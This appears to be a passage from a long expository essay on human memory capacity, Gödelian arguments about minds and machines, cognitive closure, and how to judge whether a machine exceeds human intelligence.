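### What people retain over a lifetime

Chunks depend on long-term memory, which is much harder to measure because people can't list everything they know. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer (not Rolf Landauer, who calculated the energy needed to erase a bit) used how quickly people learn and forget to estimate how much information long-term memory holds.

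A 1973 experiment by Lionel Standing shows how such an estimate can work. He showed people 10,000 pictures for five seconds each. When he later gave them pairs of one old and one new picture, they chose the old one 83 percent of the time. Suppose that a brain stores a random *b*-bit label for each picture, and that a picture looks familiar if its label matches a stored one.

1. A new picture matches one of the 10,000 stored labels by accident with a probability of about 1 − *e*^(−10,000/2^*b*).
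2. When that happens, both pictures look familiar and the person has to guess, so the error rate is half this probability.
3. An error rate of 17 percent requires 2^*b* to be about 24,000, which makes *b* about 14.6 bits.

Over five seconds, that is 2.9 bits per second. Landauer applied similar reasoning to experiments with text, pictures and other material, and found that people retained roughly 2 bits per second. At that rate, a person would accumulate about 3 × 10⁹ bits over 70 years of 16-hour days. Landauer tried several methods, some of which allowed for forgetting, and all gave estimates of around 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes.

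Estimates of human memory capacity reflect what tests detect, and more demanding tests detect more. In 2008 Timothy Brady and colleagues showed people 2,500 objects for three seconds each. People could later distinguish an object they had seen from an entirely different one 92 percent of the time, from another object of the same kind 88 percent of the time, and from the same object in a different state or position 87 percent of the time. They had therefore stored more than a rough label, and nobody knows how much detail a still more demanding test would detect.

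Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi estimated in 2019 that an English speaker learns about 12.5 million bits of information about the language, mostly word meanings. That is about 1.6 megabytes, just over 1 percent of Landauer's total.

### What synapses could store

The other approach is to work out how much the brain's hardware could hold, which requires knowing how much each synapse can store. Tom Bartol and colleagues estimated this in 2015 by examining a tiny block of a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain important for forming memories. In a few places, the same axon formed two synapses with the same dendrite. The two synapses in each pair had received the same signals, so if synapses adjusted their strength perfectly, they should have been exactly the same size.

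The two synapses in each pair were very similar in size, although synapses in general varied by a factor of about 60. Bartol's team calculated from the small differences within pairs that a synapse could have about 26 distinguishable sizes. Since larger synapses are usually stronger, the team concluded that each synapse could store 4.7 bits (log₂ 26). Mohammad Samavat and colleagues analysed the same region with a different method in 2024 and found 24 distinguishable sizes and a capacity of 4.1 to 4.6 bits.

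Other parts of the brain may store less. In 2018 Cailey Bromer and colleagues applied Bartol's method to a neighbouring region, the dentate gyrus, and found only 2.7 bits per synapse. Half an hour after they stimulated the incoming fibres to strengthen the synapses, the figure was 3.7 bits. Anyone who applies Bartol's figure to a whole human brain is assuming that its billions of neurons resemble those in a tiny sample of rat tissue.

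Zheng and Meister make that assumption and multiply 10¹⁴ synapses by 5 bits to get 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 60 terabytes, which they round to 50. The estimate is uncertain by much more than this rounding. The lowest synapse count mentioned earlier, 15 trillion, gives 5 terabytes at 2.7 bits per synapse, and the highest, 2,000 trillion, gives about 1,200 terabytes at 4.7 bits.

Estimates of memory capacity depend even more on the assumed unit of storage than on the number of units. *Unifying Computing and Cognition* assumes that neurons, rather than synapses, store information, and arrives at only 1 to 10 gigabytes. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate in fibroblasts*, lists evidence that long-lasting memories may not be stored in synapses at all. Most of the small protrusions that carry synapses in the hippocampus are replaced every two weeks,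 yet memories can last for decades. Fly larvae that learn to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, although the relevant synapses break down during metamorphosis. Cook speculates that cells store memories through the activity of their genes. That idea is far from established, but if anything like it is true, counting synapses does not measure memory capacity.

### A gap of four orders of magnitude

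Zheng and Meister compare this capacity with the most information that could ever get into a brain. They allow two sources:

- **Genes.** The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ bases. Each is one of four, so it carries 2 bits, which makes 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about 0.75 gigabytes.
- **Experience.** A hundred years contains about 3.2 × 10⁹ seconds. At 10 bits per second, that is 3.2 × 10¹⁰ bits, or about 4 gigabytes.

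The total is just under 5 gigabytes, about 13,000 times less than the synapses could hold by the same authors' reckoning.

Several of the assumptions are deliberately generous. The calculation treats every base in the genome as independently shaping the brain, although many have nothing to do with it. It also assumes that people learn at full speed 24 hours a day and never forget anything. Zheng and Meister describe their imaginary learner as working at the limit of a champion card memoriser, but the calculation uses 10 bits per second, and such a memoriser would take in 17.7. At that higher rate, experience would supply 7 gigabytes. Even 50 bits per second would supply only 20 gigabytes, so the exact speed makes little difference.

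The bound depends on the assumption that the brain stores only what passes through this slow channel. To fill 5 × 10¹⁴ bits in a hundred years, a person would have to store about 160,000 bits every second. That is far more than 10 bits per second, but less than 2 percent of what one optic nerve carries, even by the lower estimate. So the bound is reliable only if the brain discards nearly everything that people don't consciously notice. Zheng and Meister think it does, and their kitten example supports this for simple visual patterns. It is harder to say how much a person's synapses record when the person learns to ride a bicycle or play the violin, because nobody has measured those skills in bits.

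Even if the bound is right, that does not mean more than 99.9 percent of the brain's storage is empty, because a few instructions can determine a very large structure. Zheng and Meister note that the human retina has many millions of neurons but only about 100 types, and that cells of the same type connect in the same way across the whole retina. Synapses that follow a repeated pattern like this take up a lot of the 50 terabytes but contain very little information that is not already in the genes. Chance events during growth also create differences between synapses that are neither learned nor inherited.

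Memories may also use synapses inefficiently. In a simple model of memory that John Hopfield published in 1982, *N* neurons connect to one another and can reliably store about 0.14*N* random patterns of *N* bits each. The network has about *N*²/2 connections, so each one stores only about 0.28 bits. If real synapses can hold 5 bits but store only 0.28, this would account for a factor of 18, or a little more than one of the four orders of magnitude. In exchange, the network can recover a whole pattern from a damaged part of it. Landauer similarly suggested in 1986 that people can retrieve facts so flexibly because their brains have far more hardware than the facts alone require. Synapses use a lot of energy, so it would be surprising if natural selection had kept so many that served no purpose.

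Five gigabytes is a bound on what a person could inherit and learn, if the assumptions about learning are right, while fifty terabytes is roughly what it would take to record the strength of every synapse. Anyone trying to copy a brain would need the larger amount of storage, because nobody knows how to read the memories without the synapses, or which differences between synapses are safe to ignore. An engineer building a different kind of mind might need only the smaller amount.

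The figures engineers can rely on are performance limits for specific tasks. Most untrained adults can repeat seven digits, give or take two. The best card memorisers can memorise a pack in about 13 seconds, and expert typists manage about 10 bits per second copying English. Other researchers can repeat these measurements, and a machine can attempt the same tasks. Training will change some of the numbers, but each describes a definite achievement. Estimates of what the brain can store run from about 10⁹ bits to nearly 10¹⁶, and estimates of its speed run from 3 bits per second to well over a billion bits per second. Better measurements would narrow these ranges a little, but most of the difference will remain until researchers agree whether they mean what a person can report, what a body can do or what the cells could hold.

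## Whether there are limits to what humans can understand

Measurements in bits and chunks describe how much people can take in, but not what they can understand. Someone who can hold only four chunks in mind can still follow a long proof by writing down each step. A limit in principle would be more serious, because no amount of time, training or help could overcome it. Some philosophers and mathematicians argue that every machine has such a limit and people do not. Others argue that people must have such limits too, since human minds are products of biology, just as rats' minds are.

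### Gödel's theorem

The argument that people lack a limit that machines have starts from the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem about formal systems. A formal system has starting statements, called axioms, and rules for deriving other statements from them. A proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a computer can check it without understanding it. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes simple arithmetic leaves some true statement of arithmetic unproved.

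1. Give every formula a number. Suppose the symbol 0 has the code 1 and the symbol = has the code 2. The formula 0 = 0 then has the codes 1, 2, 1, and its number can be 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Anyone can recover the formula by finding the prime factors of 90. Proofs get numbers in a similar way.
2. Turn statements about proofs into statements about numbers. Checking a proof is a mechanical process, so "formula number *n* has a proof" becomes the claim that a number with certain arithmetical properties exists.
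3. Take this formula, which has a gap in it: "Filling the gap in formula number ___ with that same number gives a sentence that has no proof." The formula has a number of its own, say *m*. Put *m* in the gap and call the result *G*. Then *G* is about the sentence that comes from filling the gap in formula number *m* with *m*, which is *G* itself. So *G* is true exactly when the system has no proof of *G*.
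4. Suppose the system proved *G*. The proof would have a number, and the system could confirm by calculation that this number belongs to a proof of *G*. It would then have proved the opposite of *G* as well, so it would be inconsistent.
5. A consistent system therefore has no proof of *G*, and that is exactly what it takes for *G* to be true.

The system can carry out steps 4 and 5 itself, so it can prove that *if* it is consistent, then *G* is true. If it could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove *G*, which no consistent system of this kind can do. So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem. Most of the dispute about minds and machines depends on this theorem.

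A statement that cannot be proved in one system of axioms may be easy to prove in a stronger one. In 1944 Reuben Goodstein used infinite numbers to prove that certain sequences of whole numbers, which at first grow enormously, always eventually reach zero. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that the standard axioms of arithmetic are too weak to prove this. Both mathematicians and computers can get past that limit by using stronger axioms.

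### The argument that minds are not machines

The philosopher John Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the theorem to argue that no machine can be a complete model of a human mind:

1. A machine follows definite rules from definite starting assumptions, so the arithmetical statements it can produce are the ones that some formal system can prove.
2. If that system is consistent, the machine can never produce the system's sentence *G*.
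3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that *G* is true.
4. So the person can do something that the machine cannot.

Engineers could add *G* to the machine's axioms, but the improved machine would correspond to a different system with a different *G*. They could even add a rule that produces an endless series of these sentences. Lucas replies that the rule would then be part of the machine, so there would be another sentence the machine could not prove. Random choices don't help either, because a machine that chooses at random among valid steps still cannot prove *G*, and one that also takes invalid steps would sometimes produce false statements.

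Lucas argues only that a mind and a machine cannot be the same, and he accepts that machines may outdo people in nearly every respect. He also allows that a very complicated construction might one day get such questions right, but he would then say that its builders had created a mind, not a machine. If his argument is sound, engineers could not copy a human mind on an ordinary computer, because a computer follows definite rules, but they might still be able to improve on human minds.

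The physicist Roger Penrose defended similar arguments in 1989 and 1994. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* sets out the later version. Suppose that a formal system *F* captures all of a mathematician's reasoning. The mathematician knows that this reasoning is sound (it proves only truths), so *F* must be sound too. *F* remains sound when the assumption "I am *F*" is added, so the mathematician can see that the enlarged system's sentence *G* is true. But the enlarged system cannot prove *G*, even though it covers everything the mathematician can work out on that assumption. Penrose concludes from this contradiction that no such *F* exists, and infers that human understanding depends on quantum processes that no computer can simulate.

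### Whether people can see more than the machine

Alan Turing had answered an argument of this kind in 1950. He accepted that any particular machine will fail on some questions, but pointed out that people had only asserted, without proof, that the human intellect has no such limits. He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that finding a question one machine fails on does not beat all machines at once. Lucas replies that he doesn't need to beat them all, because anyone who thinks the mind is a machine must say it is some particular machine, and he only needs to find a question that machine fails on. This is a good answer to the point about many machines, but it doesn't prove that the human intellect has no such limits.

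There may be a similar gap in what a person can say. In 1962 C. H. Whiteley proposed the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, but everyone else can see that it is true and say so. The sentence is a problem for Lucas only because it is about him, just as each *G* is about one particular system, so being able to assert it doesn't make other people cleverer than he is.

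The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a more damaging objection. The proof that *G* is true works only if the system is consistent, so a person who doesn't know that it is can conclude only that if the system is consistent, then *G* is true. As *Penrose’s New Argument and Paradox* points out, the system can prove this too, so the person has no advantage over it.

Lucas argues that people can reasonably assert their own consistency. Anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system can prove every statement, whereas people are selective about what they believe, and when they notice a contradiction in their beliefs, they correct it. However, a contradiction can go unnoticed for a long time. In 1893 Gottlob Frege published the first volume of a system meant to put arithmetic on a secure foundation, and he learned that it was inconsistent only when Bertrand Russell wrote to him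 in 1902. We can reasonably believe that we are consistent, but this belief doesn't prove that we are. A machine could also correct its mistakes and treat its own consistency as very probable.

Penrose's version has the same weakness. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers thinks the most vulnerable step is the claim that we know our reasoning to be sound, and argues that this claim leads to a contradiction by itself. Mathematicians have been collectively wrong before. Alfred Kempe published a flawed proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody refuted it until Percy Heawood did in 1890. Penrose replies that only "unassailable" truths count, and that mathematicians can correct their other errors by their own standards. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objects that Penrose never makes clear which truths are unassailable.

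In 1967 Paul Benacerraf pointed out that nobody can write down *G* for a machine without a full description of the machine. So Lucas has shown at most that either people are not machines or they are machines too complicated for them to describe. The length of a synapse-by-synapse description of a brain supports Benacerraf's point. At 50 terabytes, it would take someone more than 60,000 years to read as ordinary text, without breaks. Lucas replies that other mathematicians and computers could help. But if a person needs a computer even to state *G*, it is no longer obvious that human insight has outdone the machine.

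### The idealised mathematician

No living person could read a 50-terabyte sentence, so the argument has to be about what a person could do in principle. David Boyer raised the related problem in 1983 that everything a person will ever say is finite, so a machine could store a list of it. Lucas answers that the question is what a living person *could* do, not what they will have done by the time they die.

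The comparison is therefore between two imaginary things, which the philosopher Peter Koellner describes in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018) as an idealised human mind and an idealised finite machine. Idealising a machine is easy, because its program stays the same while its time and memory become unlimited, but nobody knows what should stay the same when we idealise a person. For example, we don't know whether the ideal mathematician would still overlook things after a million years of work, or which new axioms, if any, it would have adopted. According to a review published by the Mathematical Association of America, Koellner's main difficulty with Penrose's arguments is that we have no good model of the mind to idealise.

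Lucas's argument needs an ideal mathematician who can recognise every consistent formal system as consistent. *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* calls this implausible even for an idealised mind. This requirement also comes close to assuming that the mind is not a machine, because no program has this ability. For any program, a logician can construct a formal system that is inconsistent exactly when the program halts. A program that could tell which systems are consistent would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Without this ability, step 3 of Lucas's argument fails for some systems, and the mind might be one of them.

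In a 1951 lecture, Gödel himself drew the weaker conclusion that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are problems about equations in whole numbers that no human mind can ever solve. Fano and Graziani (2011), in *Gödel and the fundamental incompleteness of human self-knowledge*, quote another remark from the lecture. If the mind were a machine, Gödel said, it could not fully understand how it works and would mistake this inability for a sign that its powers were boundless.

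If the brain is a mechanism, and if the idea of an ideal mathematician makes sense, Gödel's theorem is evidence for a limit on human minds. People could fully understand an equation and still be unable to prove that it has no solution. Every machine would also have unsolvable problems of its own. But those who think that some truths are beyond human understanding usually mean a different kind of limit, which is that we could not even form the ideas needed to state them.

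### McGinn's argument for cognitive closure

McGinn argues that the explanation of how brains produce consciousness is a truth of this kind. The argument has five premises:

1. Some natural property of the brain explains how it produces conscious experience. The alternatives are a miracle or a brute fact with no explanation.
2. Introspection cannot reveal this property. It makes us aware of our experiences but not of how they depend on the brain.
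3. Looking at the brain cannot reveal it either. The senses show us things laid out in space, and no arrangement of parts in space seems able to explain why there is any experience.
4. We cannot infer the property from what we observe in the brain. We form theoretical concepts by extending what we perceive, as when we think of molecules as very small objects, and we never need more than physical properties to explain physical observations.
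5. We have no other way of forming the concept.

It follows that human minds are closed to the property, although there is nothing mysterious about it in itself.

The fourth premise is the easiest to doubt, because scientists can use what people say about their experiences as well as observations of the brain. In 1802 Thomas Young suggested that the eye has three kinds of colour receptor. Later experimenters supported this by asking people which mixtures of light looked the same, and in the 1960s biologists measured the three kinds of cone directly. In that case, reports of experience led scientists to a hidden physical property. McGinn could reply, correctly, that the cones explain which colours look alike but not why we have visual experiences at all. But this doesn't show that a more ambitious inference from brain observations and reports of experience must fail.

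McGinn also uses the example of bats, which find their way by echoes. A complete theory of how brains produce experience would explain what a bat experiences. To understand that theory, we would need a concept of the bat's experience, which we cannot form. This is at best an argument that we cannot understand a *general* theory. McGinn recognises that we might still be able to explain our own experience.

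If McGinn is right, greater intelligence would not solve the problem. Even descendants with much larger frontal lobes would fail as long as they formed their concepts of the brain from perception and introspection. McGinn suggests that a mind might succeed if it could think about brains and consciousness the way we think about numbers, without relying on either source. An engineer trying to get past this limit would therefore have to build a different kind of mind rather than a faster copy of a human brain.

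### Problems, mysteries and rats

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people could solve even if they have not yet, from mysteries, which human minds cannot solve. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014), he calls the existence of mysteries a truism. The genes that give us arms and legs also prevent us from growing wings. In the same way, whatever lets people form some kinds of theory easily must make other kinds difficult or impossible. Chomsky thinks we should be grateful for such limits, because a mind with no built-in structure could not develop any particular ability.

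Chomsky illustrates such limits with a maze in which the right turns come at the prime-numbered junctions (the second, third, fifth, seventh, eleventh and so on). Rats cannot learn to run it, however much training they get, because they lack the concept of a prime number. What counts as a mystery depends on the species. Ants and bees navigate by instinct in ways that people can match only with instruments, and a differently structured intelligence might wonder why we find our mysteries so hard.

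Boudry and colleagues summarise an evolutionary reason, from Steven Pinker's *How the Mind Works* (1997), for expecting some things to remain beyond human understanding. Pinker argued that natural selection favoured brains that solved our ancestors' immediate practical problems, and that the extra brainpower to understand the whole universe would have been wasteful. Others argue instead that a large brain, which uses a lot of energy, would not have evolved unless the world made sense to it.

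Neither argument shows much. Our ancestors had to understand animals, tools and other people, but that doesn't guarantee that we can understand the rest of nature equally well. And Pinker's reasoning would have predicted failures that did not happen. Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago and reporting that human brains had evolved to deal with medium-sized objects moving at low speeds, so people would never understand curved space or quantum physics. Human biology has changed little since then, but people now have theories of both.

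The comparison with rats also fails in some respects. A rat in the maze gives no sign of wondering what the rule is, whereas people can ask how the brain produces consciousness and test partial answers. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks that anyone who frames a question in this way has begun the inquiry that might answer it. McGinn replies that a mind can recognise a problem without being able to solve it. For example, a mind whose ideas were all copies of things it had perceived might notice that water freezes and wonder why, but it could never form the idea of a molecule.

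Another difference is that people can build new ideas out of old ones and pass them on. Boudry and colleagues compare other animals to an adding machine, which can do only what it was built to do, and people to a computer, which can run any program. If that is right, the difference between rats and people is not just one step on a ladder that continues above us. But nobody has shown that human thought is universal in this sense, and Gödel's remark suggests that a limited mind might well seem unlimited to itself.

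### A theory that nobody can picture

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, accuse McGinn of confusing two meanings of "understand", which are finding the true theory of something and grasping that theory intuitively. They argue that his evidence concerns only intuitive grasp. McGinn writes that no property we can imagine would remove our bafflement, but a theory can be true, and people can discover it, even if it leaves them baffled.

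Intuition is often a poor guide to truth. For centuries people had an excellent grasp of the false theory that the Sun goes round the Earth. Mathematicians know a great deal about the tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube, although nobody can picture one as they picture a cube. The number of corners doubles with each dimension, from 4 for a square to 8 for a cube and 16 for a tesseract. Four edges meet at each corner of a tesseract and each edge joins two corners, so it has 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges. Quantum mechanics describes particles in ways that even physicists find hard to imagine, but its prediction for the magnetism of the electron agrees with measurement to about one part in a trillion.

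Chomsky draws a gloomier conclusion from the history of physics. Galileo and Descartes thought that to understand nature was to explain it as a machine whose parts push one another. Newton's gravity acted across empty space, which Newton himself considered absurd. According to Chomsky, scientists never made sense of this and lowered their aims, from making the world intelligible to finding intelligible theories about it. But physicists kept working on the problem. In Einstein's theory of 1915, changes in gravity spread at the speed of light, so nothing acts instantly at a distance. Einstein's theory is no more like a machine than Newton's, but it shows that an apparent mystery may come from an incomplete theory.

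Vlerick and Boudry's distinction works well against the third premise of McGinn's argument, which depends on what we can imagine finding intelligible, but less well against the fourth, which is about whether we could ever form the concept. McGinn could also say that consciousness is a special case. Suppose scientists had a theory that correctly predicted which brain states are conscious and what each is like, but nobody could see why it was true. Vlerick and Boudry would say that people had access to the truth about consciousness, while McGinn would probably say that nobody had answered the original question of how the brain produces experience. They disagree partly about what the mind can do and partly about what an explanation is for.

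### Minds with tools

Boudry and colleagues object that claims about cognitive closure usually ignore the aids that extend our thinking, just as instruments that detect ultraviolet light extend our sight. People can keep combining these aids, and even metaphors build on one another. Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system, and Newton had already helped readers understand orbits by asking them to imagine a cannonball fired from a very high mountain.

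They argue that if science does have limits, it is more likely to slow down, as each advance takes more effort than the last, than to reach a point where progress has to stop. Anyone who calls something a permanent mystery would have to show that no combination of aids, including those not yet invented, could bring us closer to solving it.

This is a strong reply to anyone who claims to know that a particular problem is unsolvable, but it doesn't show that every problem is solvable. An endless supply of tools may still leave something out, just as the infinite set of even numbers leaves out every odd number. Boudry and colleagues accept that some parts of reality may always be beyond us, and say only that it is too early to conclude that any are.

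Tools also make it harder to say who understands a result. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a computer that checked nearly 2,000 cases. In 2016 Marijn Heule and two colleagues used a supercomputer to find out whether the whole numbers can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*² are all the same colour. The computer proved that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The proof filled about 200 terabytes, more than a person could read in 60,000 years.

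No one will ever read that whole proof, but it is not an example of cognitive closure. People understand the question, each kind of step in the proof and the reasons to trust the program that checked it. They lack only the time to go through it all, and perhaps a short explanation of why the answer is 7,825. There may be no short explanation, in which case a cleverer mind would not have one either. A short proof that used a concept nobody could learn would be a better candidate for closure.

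### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch denies that any such concept exists. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can in principle understand anything that can be explained. A more advanced mind could differ from ours only in speed and memory, and we could use technology to make up the difference. His case rests partly on the theory of computation:

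1. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, if it has enough time and memory.
2. Every physical process, including the working of any brain, is one that a universal computer could simulate.
3. People can act as universal computers, because someone with enough pencils, paper and time can follow any program step by step.
4. So people can understand whatever any other mind can understand.

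The first step is well established, and anyone who thinks that brains can be copied on a computer already accepts much of the second. The third is true if someone else supplies the program. The weak point is the move from step 3 to step 4, because a person can follow a program without understanding what it does. The person in Searle's Chinese room carries out every instruction correctly but understands no Chinese. If someone worked through the program of a superior mind with pencil and paper, any new understanding would belong to the mind they were simulating and not to them.

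The same reasoning would also lead to false conclusions about computers. A home computer from the 1980s, with unlimited extra memory, could run any program that a modern one can, but that doesn't mean the word processor installed on it could learn to play chess. The hardware's ability to run the right program does not guarantee that the program already running will turn itself into that one. To reach Deutsch's conclusion, we also need to know that the ordinary human way of thinking, which he describes as guessing explanations and criticising them, can eventually arrive at every good explanation.

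Deutsch also argues that if part of the world were beyond human explanation, then as far as we could tell it might as well run on magic. But something that humans can never explain may still have a natural explanation that another mind could grasp, which is McGinn's view of consciousness. Chomsky objects that Deutsch treats "infinite" as if it meant "limitless". English contains infinitely many sentences, but none of them is in Greek. Similarly, people may keep finding better explanations forever without finding every kind.

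Even if Deutsch is right, differences in speed and memory could still be large. Simulating one second of a human brain's activity might take about 10¹⁹ calculations. A person doing one calculation per second by hand would need about 320 billion years to finish, more than 20 times the age of the universe. Computers can do the calculations, but then the person doesn't go through the reasoning and has to rely on a summary.

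Memory may matter even more for understanding. Notes let us check an argument one step at a time, but to see why the whole argument works, we often have to hold several of its parts in mind at once. People manage this by learning to treat several parts as one larger chunk. Deutsch is right in practice as well as in principle if every idea can be broken into chunks that a person can learn within a lifetime. No one will ever understand an idea that can't be broken down this way, though a person who lived forever might.

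### What could show that a limit exists

People's failure to solve a problem so far is weak evidence that they cannot solve it. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in 1994, about 357 years after Fermat wrote it down. Predictions that people would never learn something have also failed. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people would never find out what the stars are made of. Less than 25 years later, Gustav Kirchhoff used the dark lines in sunlight to identify sodium in the Sun.

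A proof would be better evidence of a limit. For about 2,000 years people looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked ruler, and in 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that there isn't one. He could do this because the rules define exactly what the two instruments can do. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways people can form concepts. McGinn later suggested that we understand things only by breaking them into elements and finding the laws by which these combine, and that consciousness cannot be explained this way. Boudry and colleagues reply that the suggestion has little connection with current cognitive science.

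They also see a paradox in McGinn's position. To know that human minds are unsuited to explaining consciousness, one would need to know a good deal about consciousness, the mind and why the two don't match. This makes it hard to identify a particular mystery, but it doesn't rule out a general argument that mysteries exist. For example, there are more real numbers than finite descriptions in any precise notation. Some numbers therefore have no description in that notation, even though nobody can use the notation to point to one of them. In the same way, Chomsky could be right that human minds have limits even if no one can say what lies beyond them.

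The most convincing evidence of a limit would probably come from comparison with another mind, which is how we know about rats' limits. Experimenters understand the rule that the rats fail to learn, and they can check whether the same rats learn easier rules in the same maze. Suppose a machine had a theory that kept making correct predictions, and it had taught people many other difficult theories. If it could not teach this one to anybody, and people with different training all got stuck at the same point however long they spent, it would be reasonable to suspect a limit in principle, although a better teacher might still succeed. The suspicion would be much stronger if psychologists had predicted where the learners would get stuck, based on experiments on how people form concepts.

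## What it means to exceed a human mind, and what AI systems have shown

People could establish that a pocket calculator beats humans at long division without finding the limits of human arithmetic. But anyone who claims that a machine exceeds the human mind has to specify which people it must beat, and at which tasks.

### Four yardsticks

There are at least four human standards to compare a machine with:

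1. what a typical person can do
2. the best that any one person has done
3. the best that all people together have done, with the help of their tools
4. the most that any human could ever do

The typical person is the easiest standard to measure, since researchers can give a task to a few hundred adults and take the median score. It is often a low standard. In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2021) imagines a company that excuses its new "human-level" AI for being unable to multiply 317 by 913 on the grounds that most people can't either.

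The standard for the best person is the human record. A machine that beats the record has done better than anyone so far, even if someone later does better still. Chalmers defines "AI" as at least matching an average human and "AI+" as exceeding the most intelligent one. He fixes the human baseline at its current level, so future enhancements to people's brains would not raise it.

People working together usually do better than any one person, but not always. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cites a 1999 game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, beat a team of thousands of players who chose their moves together in an online forum.

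A machine can never outdo people whose tools include that machine. The comparison makes sense only if people do without it, or if we count only the tools that existed by a fixed date, such as 2020.

Surveys and records can't establish the most that any human could ever do, so comparing AI systems with that limit requires at least an upper bound on human performance. Yampolskiy suggests finding one by measuring how fast an average person learns something and showing that they couldn't finish learning it even in a life of 120 years. For example, someone who read 238 words per minute nonstop for 120 years would read about 15 billion words. Developers have trained language models on more than a thousand times as much text, so no human could learn from all of it. But this shows only that people can't acquire a skill by reading that much text, since they might acquire the same skill from far less.

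The counter-claim that the limits of human mental capacity are poorly defined therefore applies only to claims about the most any human could ever do. The other three yardsticks depend on what people have actually done, which researchers can observe. Even Good's ultraintelligent machine has to surpass only "any man however clever", which most naturally means the cleverest actual person, not the cleverest possible one.

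### Whether intelligence has a single scale

Any of these standards is easier to apply to one task than to a whole mind. Chalmers at first assumes that some measure gives every system, human or artificial, an intelligence value. Many psychologists accept something like this for people, because those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. They call the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. Critics reply that *g* is a product of the statistical method.

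Even a scale that ranks minds correctly may not measure the distances between them. Chalmers defines superintelligence as being at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Suppose that a mouse scores 1, the most intelligent human 1,000 and a machine 2,500. The machine is superintelligent, because it is 1,500 points ahead of the human, who is only 999 points ahead of the mouse. But if we take the base-10 logarithm of each score, the scores become 0, 3 and 3.4, and the machine is not superintelligent, because it is only 0.4 points ahead of the human, who is 3 points ahead of the mouse. Chalmers recognises this problem and says that the measure has to fit our intuitive sense of intelligence. The machine is more intelligent than the human on either scale.

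Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that does not rely on a notion of intelligence. It uses a capacity G, such as programming ability, that helps its possessor build systems with more G. The argument requires that people can build a system with more G than they have, and that large enough increases in G also increase some other capacity we care about, such as a particular kind of reasoning.

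A 2009 post on the blog Rationally Speaking, responding to a talk by Chalmers, complained that G was an unspecified quantity with an unspecified link to other abilities. This is a fair criticism of an argument for runaway improvement, which fails unless G amplifies itself. It matters less to whether engineers can improve on human minds, because they can do that at any task that someone has named and measured. Chalmers also warns that abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines.

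Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because minds differ along many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, but is much worse than people at most other things. Nobody knows how to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Kelly expects machines to exceed humans in many dimensions, but thinks no single machine will do everything better, just as no single machine today beats an average person at every physical task.

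Even when minds are compared on many dimensions, one clearly exceeds another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. Kelly is right that this would rarely happen if abilities were independent. If two minds were equally likely to be ahead on each of ten independent abilities, the chance that one would lead on all ten would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or one in 512. But abilities that draw on the same resources are not independent. Training a larger network on more text tends to improve its performance on many tasks at once.

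Kelly also argues that a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist. That is a good argument when both have the same resources, but a modern general-purpose laptop plays far better chess than the specialised chess computers of the 1980s. Engineers can also combine several specialised programs in one system. Yampolskiy points out that people cannot easily pool their abilities this way. He thinks a system combining the AI programs of 2020 would have outperformed any individual person on average across all possible problems, but perhaps not humanity as a whole.

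AI researchers do use single scales, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On software engineering alone, Fable leads by 167 to 164, so a programmer who looked only at the overall score would choose the wrong model.

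### Whether every mind is a specialist

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that all intelligence is specialised, whether for being an octopus or for being human. He supported this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method does better than chance on average across all possible problems. For example, there are eight possible sequences of three coin tosses. Whatever the first two tosses are, the third is heads in one sequence and tails in another. If all eight sequences are equally likely, every method of predicting the third toss will be right half the time on average.

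Yudkowsky replied that the theorem is irrelevant, because in our world some sequences are much more likely than others. Most of what we encounter has patterns, and some methods can find more kinds of pattern than others can. Yudkowsky's examples include three ways of predicting coin tosses:

- A fixed rule always gives heads a probability of 73 percent. Nothing beats it for a coin that lands heads 73 percent of the time, but it does badly with most other coins.
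- Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*h* + *t* + 2) after *h* heads and *t* tails. It starts at 50 percent, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives about 67 percent. It works for a coin with any fixed bias.
- A person can also notice that the sequence heads, tails, tails keeps repeating, and then predict every toss. Laplace's rule would only settle on a probability of one-third for heads.

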